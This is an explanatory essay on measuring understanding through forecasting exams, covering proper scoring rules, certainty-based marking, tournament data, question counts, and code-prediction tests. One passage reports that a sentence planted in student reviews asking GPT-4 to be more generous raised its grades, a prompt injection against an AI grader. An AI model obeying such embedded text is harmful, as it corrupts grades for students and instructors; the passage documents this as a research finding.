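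They then tested whether probabilities measured knowledge better, by controlling how much each student knew and comparing that with the student's marks. They gave 507 students a test on obscure subjects such as the construction of Kentucky rifles. Each student first read a fact sheet with enough information to rule out one, two, three or all four of the wrong answers to each question that counted. A third of the students picked one answer, a third ranked the five answers, and a third gave probabilities. The researchers estimated that a 25-question test marked right or wrong would need 16 more questions to be as reliable as the same test with probabilities, or 13 more to be as reliable as the one with rankings.

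In theory, if every student had used probabilities perfectly, the marks would have reproduced their knowledge without error. In practice, two students who misunderstood the system or refused to cooperate substantially lowered the reliability of the marks for the whole group of 169, and the comparison above appears to leave them out. Ranking did almost as well and is easier to teach, but it can't distinguish 51% confidence in an answer from 99%.

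University College London adopted a simpler version for its medical students. The physiologist Gardner-Medwin describes the scheme, later called *certainty-based marking*, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*. Students answer each question and state one of three levels of certainty. If q is the probability that the answer is right, the marks are as follows.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | Best choice when q is |
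|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | q | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4q − 2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9q − 6 | above 80% |

Each threshold is the probability at which two levels have equal expected marks. For example, 4q − 2 exceeds q when q is above 2/3. The scheme is proper but not strictly proper, since a student who is 85% sure and one who is 99% sure should both choose level 3. For true/false questions, the marks roughly follow the logarithmic rule.

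Gardner-Medwin analysed 107 voluntary practice sessions in the weeks before an exam. Answers at the three confidence levels were right 56%, 71% and 83% of the time, each within the range where that level was the best choice. He found significant overconfidence in four sessions and significant underconfidence in none. Men chose the highest level for 58% of the questions and women for 31%, mostly because the men in this self-selected group knew more. At each level, men and women were right about equally often.

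In real exams, underconfidence was a more common problem than overconfidence. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 exams, each with more than 300 students and at least 250 true/false questions. The examiners corrected for poor calibration by moving a student's answers to the certainty level that fitted the student's success rate. If a student got 75% right at level 3, for instance, those answers received level 2 marks. Correcting for underconfidence raised the score by more than two percentage points on 18% of exam papers, and correcting for overconfidence did so on 3.1%. Perhaps students became more cautious once a wrong answer could make them fail the exam.

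With this correction, the marks were also more consistent. The correlation between students' scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for counting correct answers. In the weakest third of each class, where examiners decide who fails, the correlation was 0.56 with the correction and 0.43 for counting correct answers.

With the correction, no student fails because of poor calibration alone. It also removes much of the reason to be well calibrated, though students still gain by separating the answers they can rely on from the ones they can't. An exam that tests understanding could reasonably accept this tradeoff, but it would need many questions per level, because a success rate based on a handful of outcomes is mostly luck.

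Gardner-Medwin's later *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* found that students had trouble with final marks that looked lower than their percentage of correct answers. This difficulty will be greater with forecasts. A student who knows everything can get full marks in a medical exam, but in an outcome-graded exam, even a perfect understanding of an event with a 70% chance leads to an average Brier score of 0.21.

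### How a pass mark undoes the incentive

Under a proper rule, examinees get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but most examinees want to pass, and a pass mark can reward exaggeration. Suppose an exam has one question and the pass mark is a Brier score of 0.04 or less, which is what a forecast of 80% scores if the answer is Yes. An examinee who thinks Yes has a 70% chance and reports 70% will fail either way, with a score of 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No. If the same examinee reports 100%, a Yes gives a score of 0, so by the examinee's own estimate the chance of passing is 70%.

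More questions don't automatically solve this. Suppose an exam has ten unrelated questions, each with a 70% chance of Yes, and a pass mark of 0.10. An honest examinee passes only if all ten come out Yes, which has a 2.8% chance. Someone who reports 90% on each passes if at most one comes out No, which has a 14.9% chance. The pass mark is unreasonable because an honest expert would average 0.21, but an examiner used to ordinary exams could easily set it. Examiners should work out what a well-informed, honest examinee would score before setting a pass mark. Letter grades cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since each grade boundary is a kind of pass mark.

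In theory, a lottery can restore the incentive to report honestly. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, propose giving a fixed prize if the forecaster's error is smaller than a random number. In an exam, the examiner would draw a number between 0 and 1 and pass the examinee if their Brier score is below it. The chance of passing is then 1 minus the Brier score. An examinee who believes an event is 70% likely expects a 79% chance of passing if they report 70%, and a 70% chance if they report 100%.

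Hossain and Okui were addressing a different problem. When researchers pay people in proportion to their score, cautious people shade their forecasts towards 50% to avoid a very bad result. With only one prize, the forecaster can only maximise the chance of winning it, so attitudes to risk no longer matter. This suits an experiment better than an exam, because somebody who knows nothing and says 50% would pass 75% of the time, making the certificate almost worthless.

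### Ranking examinees against each other

Competition distorts forecasts too. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she gets the better score if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

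Real contestants have noticed this. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a competition can be strictly truthful only if it picks the winner partly by chance. Without chance, the rule for picking the winner has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same winner in every case, so honesty can't be strictly better than every alternative.

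Their own design, called ELF, is again a lottery. With n forecasters and marks between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, each forecaster wins with a chance of

1/n + (1/n) × (own mark − average mark of the others).

The forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports it honestly and her rival reports 90%. If she exaggerates and reports 95%, her chance falls to 49.4%. Honesty improves her chance by only about one percentage point, and the most accurate forecaster often loses. In a class of 100, nobody can have more than a 2% chance of the prize.

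A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This requires independent questions, which an exam on one explanation rarely has. In the asthma exam, the answers to the subgroup and dose questions both depend on whether mechanism A is right.

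An exam doesn't need a winner, so the simplest fix is to score each examinee individually and publish no ranking. That may not be enough if other people rank the examinees. Witkowski and colleagues note that recruiters use Kaggle contests to hire the developers of the best-performing programs. If employers used exam scores the same way, examinees would again have a reason to gamble.

### What people do when they see the incentives

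All these results assume that people work out what is best for them. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this for binarized scoring, which many economists regarded as the best method available. They told students the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them how likely red was, so the correct answer was the number they had just read. An $8 prize depended on the report, as in these examples.

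| Reported probability of red | Chance of the prize if red | Chance of the prize if blue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |

The researchers told every group that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chances of winning for each possible report, and 41.5% of its reports were false, compared with 21.7% in another group that did not see them. When the true probability was not 50%, the gap was wider, at 52.8% against 20.3%. False reports in the group that saw the chances mostly moved towards 50%.

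The table shows why a false report can be attractive. If a student who knows that red has an 80% chance reports 70%, her chance of winning falls by five percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss, but red is four times as likely, so her overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it secured a 75% chance whatever happened. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports to 32.5%, still well above the level in the group that saw no figures. In a separate test, students chose between pairs of lotteries like those in the table, with no mention of beliefs, and most failed to pick the best pair.

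Such hedging can hide real differences between people. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men were more overconfident than women about their performance in a competition. They found this difference only when participants did not see the detailed incentives. In an exam, hedging towards 50% could likewise make well-taught examinees look like those who had learnt nothing.

Practice on questions that resolve quickly probably prepares examinees better for an outcome-graded exam than either giving them a table of payoffs or telling them only that honesty is best. Danz and colleagues did the latter and offered the details afterwards to anyone who asked. Only one of 60 students asked, but the prize was $8. An examinee with a career at stake will look up the rule, and keeping it secret would be hard to defend. The medical students in London knew their mark scheme in full and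 used it reasonably well after a lot of practice with feedback, although their scheme was also easier to understand because it awarded marks directly, without a lottery.

### Scoring written answers

A single probability shows little about why an examinee expects something. In a written forecast, the examinee can give more detail, such as that the drug will help mainly patients with high protein levels, that doubling the dose will add little, and that side effects will be mild. But grading the forecast by general impression would again rely on an examiner's judgment, which the exam was meant to avoid.

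Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, developed a way to apply proper scoring rules to text. They tested it on courses where students review each other's homework and an instructor's review serves as the answer key. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of all submissions to an assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the proof is complete".
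2. It records whether each instructor's review agrees or disagrees with each point. The frequencies give a prior probability for every point.
3. It reads the student's review and records whether the student agrees, disagrees or says nothing.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's record with the instructor's. If the student says nothing about a point, this counts as a forecast equal to the prior.

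If 80% of proofs are complete, a student who doesn't mention completeness is scored as if they had said 80%. Filling a review with guesses therefore gains nothing on average. Wu and Hartline proved this for students who haven't read the homework, even if the language model misreads their text or they try to trick it. For students who have read the homework, the proof that honesty is best assumes that the language model makes no mistakes.

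The researchers compared the resulting scores with students' overall course grades in three classes. The most consistent version of the method had rank correlations of 0.65, 0.63 and 0.59 with those grades, while the instructor's marks for the same reviews had correlations of 0.55, 0.48 and 0.47. The classes had only 12 to 24 reviewers each, so the advantage may be partly due to chance. Asking GPT-4 directly for a grade gave correlations of 0.58, 0.46 and 0.43, and was also easy to cheat. When the researchers added a sentence to the reviews telling the model to be slightly more generous, grades rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

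For a forecasting exam, the published trial report could replace the instructor's review, and reports of similar trials could supply the priors. One serious mismatch is that Wu and Hartline assume a student either knows a point for certain or knows nothing beyond the prior. That is reasonable for someone who has just read a proof, but a forecaster is usually somewhere in between. Their method would treat "the double dose will probably add little" as either full certainty or silence. It would be safer to have examinees attach a probability to each claim and to use the language model only to match the claims to the report.

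### Equally proper rules can teach different habits

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) found in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* that the choice of strictly proper rule can affect the forecaster as well as the marks, even though every such rule makes the same report optimal. They trained copies of one language model on 7,076 questions about news events, with a different scoring rule as the reward for each copy, and tested them on 965 others. They used the three common rules and two from the *beta family*, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most.

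Before training, the model's Brier score was 0.186. Training with either the Brier or the logarithmic rule lowered it to about 0.165. The logarithmic copy was better calibrated, with an average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the Brier copy. The copy trained with a beta rule that put most of its weight on errors near 50% did worst, with a Brier score of 0.173 and an average gap of 9.5 points.

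During training, the model gave several answers to each question and became more likely to give the ones that scored above the average for that question. The same forecast is best under every scoring rule, but how much better one imperfect forecast scores than another depends on the rule, so training with different rules changed the copies of the model in different ways.

Some of the differences were due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random starting points for each of the two main rules, the copies trained with the logarithmic rule had slightly better average Brier scores, reversing the original order. The errors still differed in kind. The copies trained with the Brier score made more use of relevant information, while those trained with the logarithmic rule had less bias and less random variation.

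The researchers suggest that people may respond differently to the choice of rule, or less strongly. Human examinees get far less practice than a model in training, and Danz and colleagues' students often misread a single rule in front of them. But an examinee who practises with one rule for months could plausibly form habits from it, such as avoiding extreme forecasts because of the logarithmic penalty. The practice questions should therefore use the same rule as the exam.

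## How many questions a reliable grade needs

A good forecast can get a bad mark under any proper scoring rule. If the asthma drug works by mechanism A but the subgroup question happens to come out No, an examinee who understood the adviser and said 85% gets a Brier score of 0.72, while a believer in mechanism B who said 15% gets 0.02. Anyone who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that the second examinee understood the drug better.

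Luck averages out over many questions. The exam needs more questions when the effect of luck on scores is larger relative to the difference in understanding that the exam should detect.

### The 84-question example

Imagine an exam on which every question has a 70% chance of coming out Yes. One examinee knows this and always says 70%, for an expected score of 0.21. Another knows nothing and always says 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Knowledge is therefore worth 0.04 per question, but the luck is much larger. The informed examinee scores 0.09 after a Yes and 0.49 after a No, so the standard deviation of that score, roughly its typical distance from 0.21 on a single question, is

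(0.49 − 0.09) × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.18.

The average score over n independent questions has a standard deviation of 0.183/√n, called the standard error. A common requirement is that a gap be at least two standard errors wide, because luck alone seldom produces one that large. A gap of 0.04 meets this requirement with at least 84 questions, since 2 × 0.183/√84 ≈ 0.04.

A ten-question exam is far too short for a reliable grade. The informed examinee wins if three or fewer answers are No, ties if four are, and loses if five or more are, so the uninformed examinee wins 15% of the time and ties 20%. With 84 questions, the uninformed examinee wins less than 3% of the time.

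Even 84 questions is a lenient figure, because the informed examinee's lead is two standard errors only on average and will be smaller in about half of such exams. For an 80% chance of a lead of at least two standard errors, the exam would need about 170 questions.

The number of questions needed falls quickly as the true chance, p, moves away from 0.5, because the examinee then has more to know. The exam needs 16p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)² questions to put the gap at two standard errors.

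| True chance of Yes | Expected score of someone who knows it | Advantage over always saying 50% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 384 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 29 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 9 |

Well-written questions can therefore greatly reduce the number needed. At 85%, the figure for the asthma subgroup question, 17 questions would be enough. Two people who hold opposite beliefs are even easier to tell apart. Suppose an adviser explains five unrelated drugs, and the exam has one question on each, as good as the subgroup question. Someone who rightly says 85% every time will outscore someone who says 15% every time in 97% of such exams.

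### Questions that go wrong together

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, meaning that a surprise on one doesn't change the chance of a surprise on another. Questions about a single trial are rarely independent. If the asthma trial happens to recruit unusual patients, the answers on subgroups, doses and side effects may all go against the forecasts. A war or a recession can likewise upset many forecasts about public events.

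If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 84 questions are worth 16. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 in this case. An exam with that much correlation throughout could not match 84 independent questions however long it was.

Spreading the questions over separate sources of luck makes the grade more reliable. Suppose an exam has seven questions on each of 12 trials, again 84 in total, with a correlation of 0.3 within a trial and none between trials. Each set of seven is equivalent to 2.5 independent questions, so the whole exam is equivalent to 30. To match 84 independent questions, the examiner would need 34 trials and about 235 questions, or one question from each of 84 trials.

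But an exam on one explanation can't spread its questions so freely. If mechanism A is false, everybody who understood the adviser and believed the explanation will do badly, and more questions about A will only confirm that it's false. Such an exam can give strong evidence about whether the explanation is true but little about which examinees understood it best.

### Correcting for difficulty and timing

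So far we have assumed that every examinee answers the same questions at the same time. Participants in forecasting tournaments usually don't, and the organisers have developed corrections that an exam can also use. Much of the evidence comes from two projects. In the Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The same agency later launched the other, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

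People who choose their own questions may do well just by choosing easy ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the usual remedy, which is to standardise scores within each question:

standardised score = (own score − average score on the question) / standard deviation of scores on the question.

Suppose one examinee gets a Brier score of 0.16 on a question where the average is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.20. Another gets 0.04 on an easy question where the average is also 0.04. The second examinee's score is lower, and therefore better, but only the first examinee beat the average for the question, by one standard deviation.

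Standardising works better for analysing results than for setting the marks people compete for, because dividing by the standard deviation gives people a reason to submit forecasts they don't believe. Imagine that half of a large class forecasts 80% and the other half 90%. The standard deviation of their scores is 0.015 if the answer is Yes and 0.085 if it is No. Dividing by these numbers makes a small improvement in score count for far more after a Yes than after a No. An examinee who believes the probability is 80% would then get the best expected result by forecasting 96%. Subtracting the average without dividing avoids the problem, since one person's forecast hardly changes the average in a large class.

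According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the Good Judgment Project's leaderboards gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of their peers on it, so there was nothing to gain by avoiding hard questions.

Timing matters because most events become easier to predict as they approach. The project's volunteers could revise their forecasts, so it scored each person's latest forecast every day and averaged the daily scores. For days before someone's first forecast, it again filled in the median. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), a study of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, instead used a statistical model in which accuracy depends on the person, the question and the logarithm of the time left until resolution, and took the person's effect as the estimate of skill. An exam can avoid most of this problem by collecting everyone's forecasts on the same day.

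### Item response theory

Standardising treats all questions as equally informative once it has allowed for difficulty. *Item response theory*, which test designers use for exams such as the SAT, drops that assumption and estimates the skill of the people and the properties of the questions together. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

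Here θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with skill. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. If b = 0 and a = 2, a person with a skill of 1 has an 88% chance, and a person with a skill of −1 has a 12% chance. If a is 0.3 instead, the chances are 57% and 43%, so the answer is weak evidence of either person's skill.

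Bo and colleagues adapted the model because a probability forecast is neither right nor wrong. They rounded each forecast to one of six values between 0% and 100% and modelled the chance of each resulting Brier score. In their model, a question is difficult if only very skilled forecasters are likely to score well on it, and it discriminates well if scores improve steeply with skill. The estimate of a person's skill depends on a weighted sum of their Brier scores, in which the most discriminating questions count most.

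They applied this to 241 of the Good Judgment Project's most active forecasters and 157 yes/no questions. The discrimination estimates ranged from 0.04 to 10.43, so some questions were almost useless for telling good forecasters from bad ones. Questions with very poor average scores tended to have this problem, since good and bad forecasters alike fail to predict a real surprise. The model also fitted 22 questions badly, and at least 13 of those ended in a change from the status quo.

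The practical gain was small. When Bo and colleagues used the first three years of data to predict how 130 of the forecasters would score in the fourth, the model's skill estimates explained 39% of the variation and plain average Brier scores explained 37%. These forecasters had answered nearly all the questions, so their averages needed less correction.

The method also needs a lot of data. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues had 1,194 participants and 32 questions. When they compared the questions' properties a month apart, their sample was still too small to estimate discrimination reliably, so they fixed it at 1. A class of 30 would be far too small for such a model. For open tournaments, where most people answer only a small share of the questions, Atanasov and Himmelstein think standardised Brier scores may be the most practical choice.

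Further caution is needed when the exam also tests whether the adviser was right. The model in Bo and colleagues doesn't allow negative discrimination, so if the people who usually do best all fail a question, it can only rate the question as uninformative and give it little weight. That is sensible if a freak event caused the failures. But the best students would also fail together if they had all learnt the same false claim from the adviser, and then the examiner would want to look at that question most closely.

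*WOMAC* (2025) proposes a different way to reduce luck: scoring each forecaster by the squared distance from a combination of the other forecasters' probabilities, instead of from the outcome. For each question, an algorithm uses the outcomes of the other questions to learn how best to combine those probabilities. If the combined forecast in the 84-question example were exactly 70%, the informed examinee would score 0 on every question and the uninformed one 0.04. But the scores now depend on what the other examinees believe. If a whole class has learnt the same mistake, students who repeat it will seem knowledgeable unless the outcomes of other questions reveal the error.

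### What the tournaments show about stable skill

Scores are not mostly luck if the people who do well on one set of questions also do better than others on the next. The Good Judgment Project asked over 100 questions in a season of about nine months and named the top 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters*. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), citing the book *Superforecasting* by the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65.

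Atanasov and Himmelstein cite lower figures from the same project, a correlation of 0.37 between people's leaderboard ranks in the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. The superforecasters' lasting success also isn't due to individual skill alone, because the project put them in elite teams, and AI Impacts lists teamwork among the things that improve accuracy.

Over shorter periods, skill looks more stable. Atanasov and Himmelstein took 515 of the project's forecasters and randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21. The correlation between the halves was 0.74. One reason it was so high, when the earlier example needed 84 questions, is that these forecasters differed in their habits as well as their knowledge. Some followed the news and revised their forecasts often, while others rarely returned, and each person's habits were very consistent.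 The correlation was 0.83 when the researchers counted only each person's last forecast on a question, and 0.68 when they counted only the first. An exam that takes one forecast per question from each person is closer to the first-forecast case, and its examinees may also be more alike than online volunteers.

Even with a correlation of 0.74, individual grades are rough. Someone who scores one standard deviation better than average on one half would typically score between 0.6 standard deviations worse than average and 2.1 better on the other half.

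People answered fewer questions in the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in 2018. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* covers 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts and answered an average of 14 of the season's 188 questions. The correlation between their accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve and on the last 94 was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the method. In the second season, 547 paid participants answered an average of 55 questions each, and the correlation rose to 0.54 with simple standardising and 0.60 with the adjustment for timing. The increase is probably due in part to more questions per person, but the two groups of participants also differed.

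The volunteers in the first season took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before they began. The researchers compared how well those tests and a track record predicted later performance. They measured the track record on the first 60 questions, fitted their models on the next 64 and tested the models on the last 64.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with accuracy on the last 64 questions |
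|---|---|
| Tests taken beforehand | 0.22 |
| Past performance, standardised by question | 0.28 |
| Past performance, also adjusted for timing | 0.36 |
| Past performance, item response model with timing | 0.41 |

Combining the tests with past performance did not noticeably improve on past performance alone. Over the whole season, intelligence correlated with accuracy at about 0.2, and the share of correct answers on the political knowledge quiz did so at about 0.1. The correlations in the Good Judgment Project data were similar, at 0.27 for intelligence and 0.10 for political knowledge. People's ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with accuracy.

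So a conventional quiz is a poor substitute for waiting for the outcomes, at least in geopolitics. Very short track records are also poor measures. In the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their accuracy so far did, until about 40 questions had resolved. An examiner with only a few outcomes might learn more from how diligently people worked than from their scores.

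Identifying the best forecaster is harder than identifying a good one. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with many contestants and about 100 questions. The more accurate of two forecasters is likely to score better, but the overall winner is often not among the most accurate, because in a large field some moderately good forecasters will be lucky enough to beat the best.

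### Certifying a person or comparing groups

Many exams don't need to grade individuals. To find out whether an adviser's explanation works better than a textbook, for example, the examiner can compare the average scores of two groups, which depend much less on each person's luck.

Suppose 50 people learn from the adviser and 50 from the textbook. The adviser's group has an expected score of 0.21 and the textbook group 0.25. Luck on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.18 in both groups. People also differ in how much they learn, so let their individual expected scores vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each person answers four questions, and no two people in a group share a question. The squared standard error of the difference between the groups is

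2 × (0.04²/50 + 0.183²/200) ≈ 0.0004,

which makes the standard error 0.02. The expected gap of 0.04 is then two standard errors wide. Four questions per person achieve for the groups what takes 84 for an individual. Certifying all 50 people in the adviser's group to the same standard would require 4,200 forecasts from them instead of 200.

Comparing groups reduces the number of questions each person must answer, but the examiner must still write just as many. Both groups can use the same 200 questions, but if everybody answered the same four, luck in those four outcomes would affect a whole group at once. If all the members of a group said 70%, the standard error would then be 0.09 however many people took part. The 200 questions should also come from many separate events, for the same reason as in an individual exam. Automated question writing makes it feasible to produce this many.

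The Good Judgment Project used this kind of comparison to test its own teaching. It randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module on probabilistic reasoning and avoiding biases. AI Impacts reports that the module took an hour and improved accuracy for at least a year. The project could establish the improvement without knowing whether any particular person had benefited.

Examinees must be assigned to the adviser or the textbook at random. If they could choose, the more diligent ones might prefer the adviser, which would then get credit for their diligence. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, training was optional for some forecasters, and those who completed it did better by about 0.4 standard deviations. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite an analysis that attributes most of this difference to the training and a smaller part to better forecasters choosing to take it.

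## Questions answered by running a program or a model

Running a program usually settles a prediction within seconds, so an examiner who needs hundreds of questions about separate events can get them in an afternoon. Getting that many from trials and elections may take years.

Programs also remove most of the luck from the score. Unless a program uses random numbers, it normally does the same thing every time it gets the same input. Someone who understands it completely can therefore give the correct answer a probability of 100% and get a Brier score of 0, which even an expert can't expect when predicting the result of a drug trial. Someone who guesses on ten yes/no questions will get them all right about once in a thousand exams.

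### Predicting what code will do

The function below takes a list of numbers and returns a position in the list, counting from 0.

```python
def mystery(numbers):
    answer = -1
    for position, number in enumerate(numbers):
        if number == 0:
            answer = position
    return answer
```

An examiner can ask about it in several ways. The questions in the table all use the list 4, 0, 7, 0, 5.

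| What the examinee predicts | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The output | What does the function return? | 3 |
| Whether a test passes | A test expects the result 1. Will the function pass? | No |
| The effect of a change | If the loop stopped at the first zero, would the result change? | Yes, from 3 to 1 |

An examinee can answer all of these by *tracing*, following the code line by line as a computer would. Tracing takes care, but it doesn't require noticing that the function finds the last zero in a list. Longer inputs make the test more demanding, because hardly anyone would trace a list of 10,000 numbers by hand. A person who knows what the function does only has to look for the last zero.

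Research on beginners suggests that tracing is related to deeper comprehension. *Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) reports earlier findings that students who explain code well also tend to trace and write it well. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) describes tracing as a foundation for explaining, and reports that students often learn both before they can write code well. These findings make correct predictions reasonable evidence of comprehension, but they don't show that every student who can trace a program knows its purpose.

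The short wait for an answer also makes cheating easy, since anyone with a computer can run the program before submitting a forecast. The exam therefore needs either supervision or programs that take too long to finish before the forecasting deadline.

### Explanations turned into code

Teachers test whether students grasp the purpose of code by asking them to explain it in plain English. Marking the explanations is slow and subjective. Smith and Zilles automated the marking by giving each explanation to the language model GPT-4, which wrote a function from it. A computer then ran the function on tests, and the explanation earned full marks if the function passed them all.

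GPT-4 was not given the original code, because it could have used the code to repair a wrong explanation. The translator in Armstrong's exam also had to work without the answer.

Smith and Zilles tried this on 6,380 exam answers, covering 42 questions, that teaching staff had already marked. They measured agreement with the staff's marks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.58, which is usually described as moderate agreement.

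In most disagreements, the answer had passed the tests but the staff had rejected it. For example, one function calculated the average of a list. The staff would give no marks to a student who described it as returning the sum of the elements divided by the length of the list, because they required the function's purpose, not its steps. GPT-4 would turn the same description into working code. Whether this is a grading error depends on what the exam is meant to test, since the student can predict every output of the function but may not recognise that it calculates an average.

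The method was also sometimes too strict. When students wrote that a function returned the text "between y and z", they meant two variables in the original code, but GPT-4 read these as the letters y and z. Smith and Zilles suggest either giving GPT-4 more context or telling students not to mention variables. Telling students is safer for an exam, since extra context might reveal what the code does. Agreement was highest on somewhat longer functions with a familiar purpose, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list. Kappa exceeded 0.8 on some of these questions.

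In *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, Denny, Prather and colleagues (2024) used the method in a programming course with 889 students at the University of Auckland. They classified 1,600 of the students' explanations by hand. Explanations of the code's overall purpose usually produced working code, line-by-line descriptions did so more often than not, and explanations containing a misconception almost never did.

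Between 96% and 99.8% of students eventually solved each of the eight tasks, but they could try up to 20 times and saw the generated code and test results after every attempt. Most needed only one or two attempts. An exam should still count only the first attempt, because students can learn the answer from the feedback.

Feedback has to be accurate for students to learn from it. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately introduced grading errors. Marking wrong answers as correct harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect a mistake when the grader marked them right. Marking correct answers as wrong harmed only some students.

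Smith, Fowler and colleagues also developed a check to separate descriptions of purpose from line-by-line descriptions. A language model matches each part of an explanation to the code it describes. "It adds up the positive numbers" is a single part that matches the whole function, whereas a line-by-line description breaks into many parts. They ignored parts about the function's opening line and counted any explanation with more than one remaining part as line-by-line. The check agreed with human labels 81% of the time (kappa 0.61).

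Testing the generated code also makes the language of the explanation matter less. *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024) describes how this could let Indian students answer in their mother tongue, so that weak English doesn't hide their understanding of the code.

### When the tests are wrong

Running a program shows what it does, but whether that is correct depends on a standard someone wrote. A test suite is a set of resolution criteria written as code, and it can be too lenient or too strict. For example, if no test list for the function above contained more than one zero, a student who wrongly thought the function found the *first* zero would pass.

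Overly strict tests were a major flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that AI companies used to compare their models. The problems come from real repairs to open-source software. A model receives the software and a description of the problem, but not the tests that its repair must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

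| Fault | Share of the audited problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation and reject other working solutions | 35.5% |
| The tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned this name, so a working repair that didn't use it would fail. Another problem came from a repair that fixed three bugs. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

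OpenAI chose 138 problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set is probably lower than the 59.4% found among them. Still, those 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the set, even though three experts had checked every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

Faulty tests can mislead an examiner. Suppose an examinee correctly understands why a repair fixes a bug and gives it a 95% chance of passing the tests. If the tests require an unstated function name, the repair fails and the examinee gets a poor Brier score of 0.90. The run showed that the repair didn't pass these tests, but not whether it fixes the bug. The examiner should let examinees read the tests first, or ask about specific behaviour, such as the output for a given input.

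OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A human examinee who has worked on a project might remember its fixes too, so an exam should use unpublished code where possible.

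OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers said that 9.4% of the tasks had tests lenient enough for incomplete repairs to pass, while AI agents supervised by humans put the figure at 4.1%.

### Predicting an AI model's decisions

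An AI model is also a program, but a large one performs too many calculations for anyone to trace, so people have to predict its decisions from a simpler idea of how it works. Researchers therefore use prediction as a standard test of whether an explanation of a model helps people. In one version, forward simulation, a person predicts the model's decision. Another is *counterfactual simulation*, which *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines as changing an attribute of the input so that the model reaches a different decision. For example, a person might have to say what income would get a rejected loan application approved.

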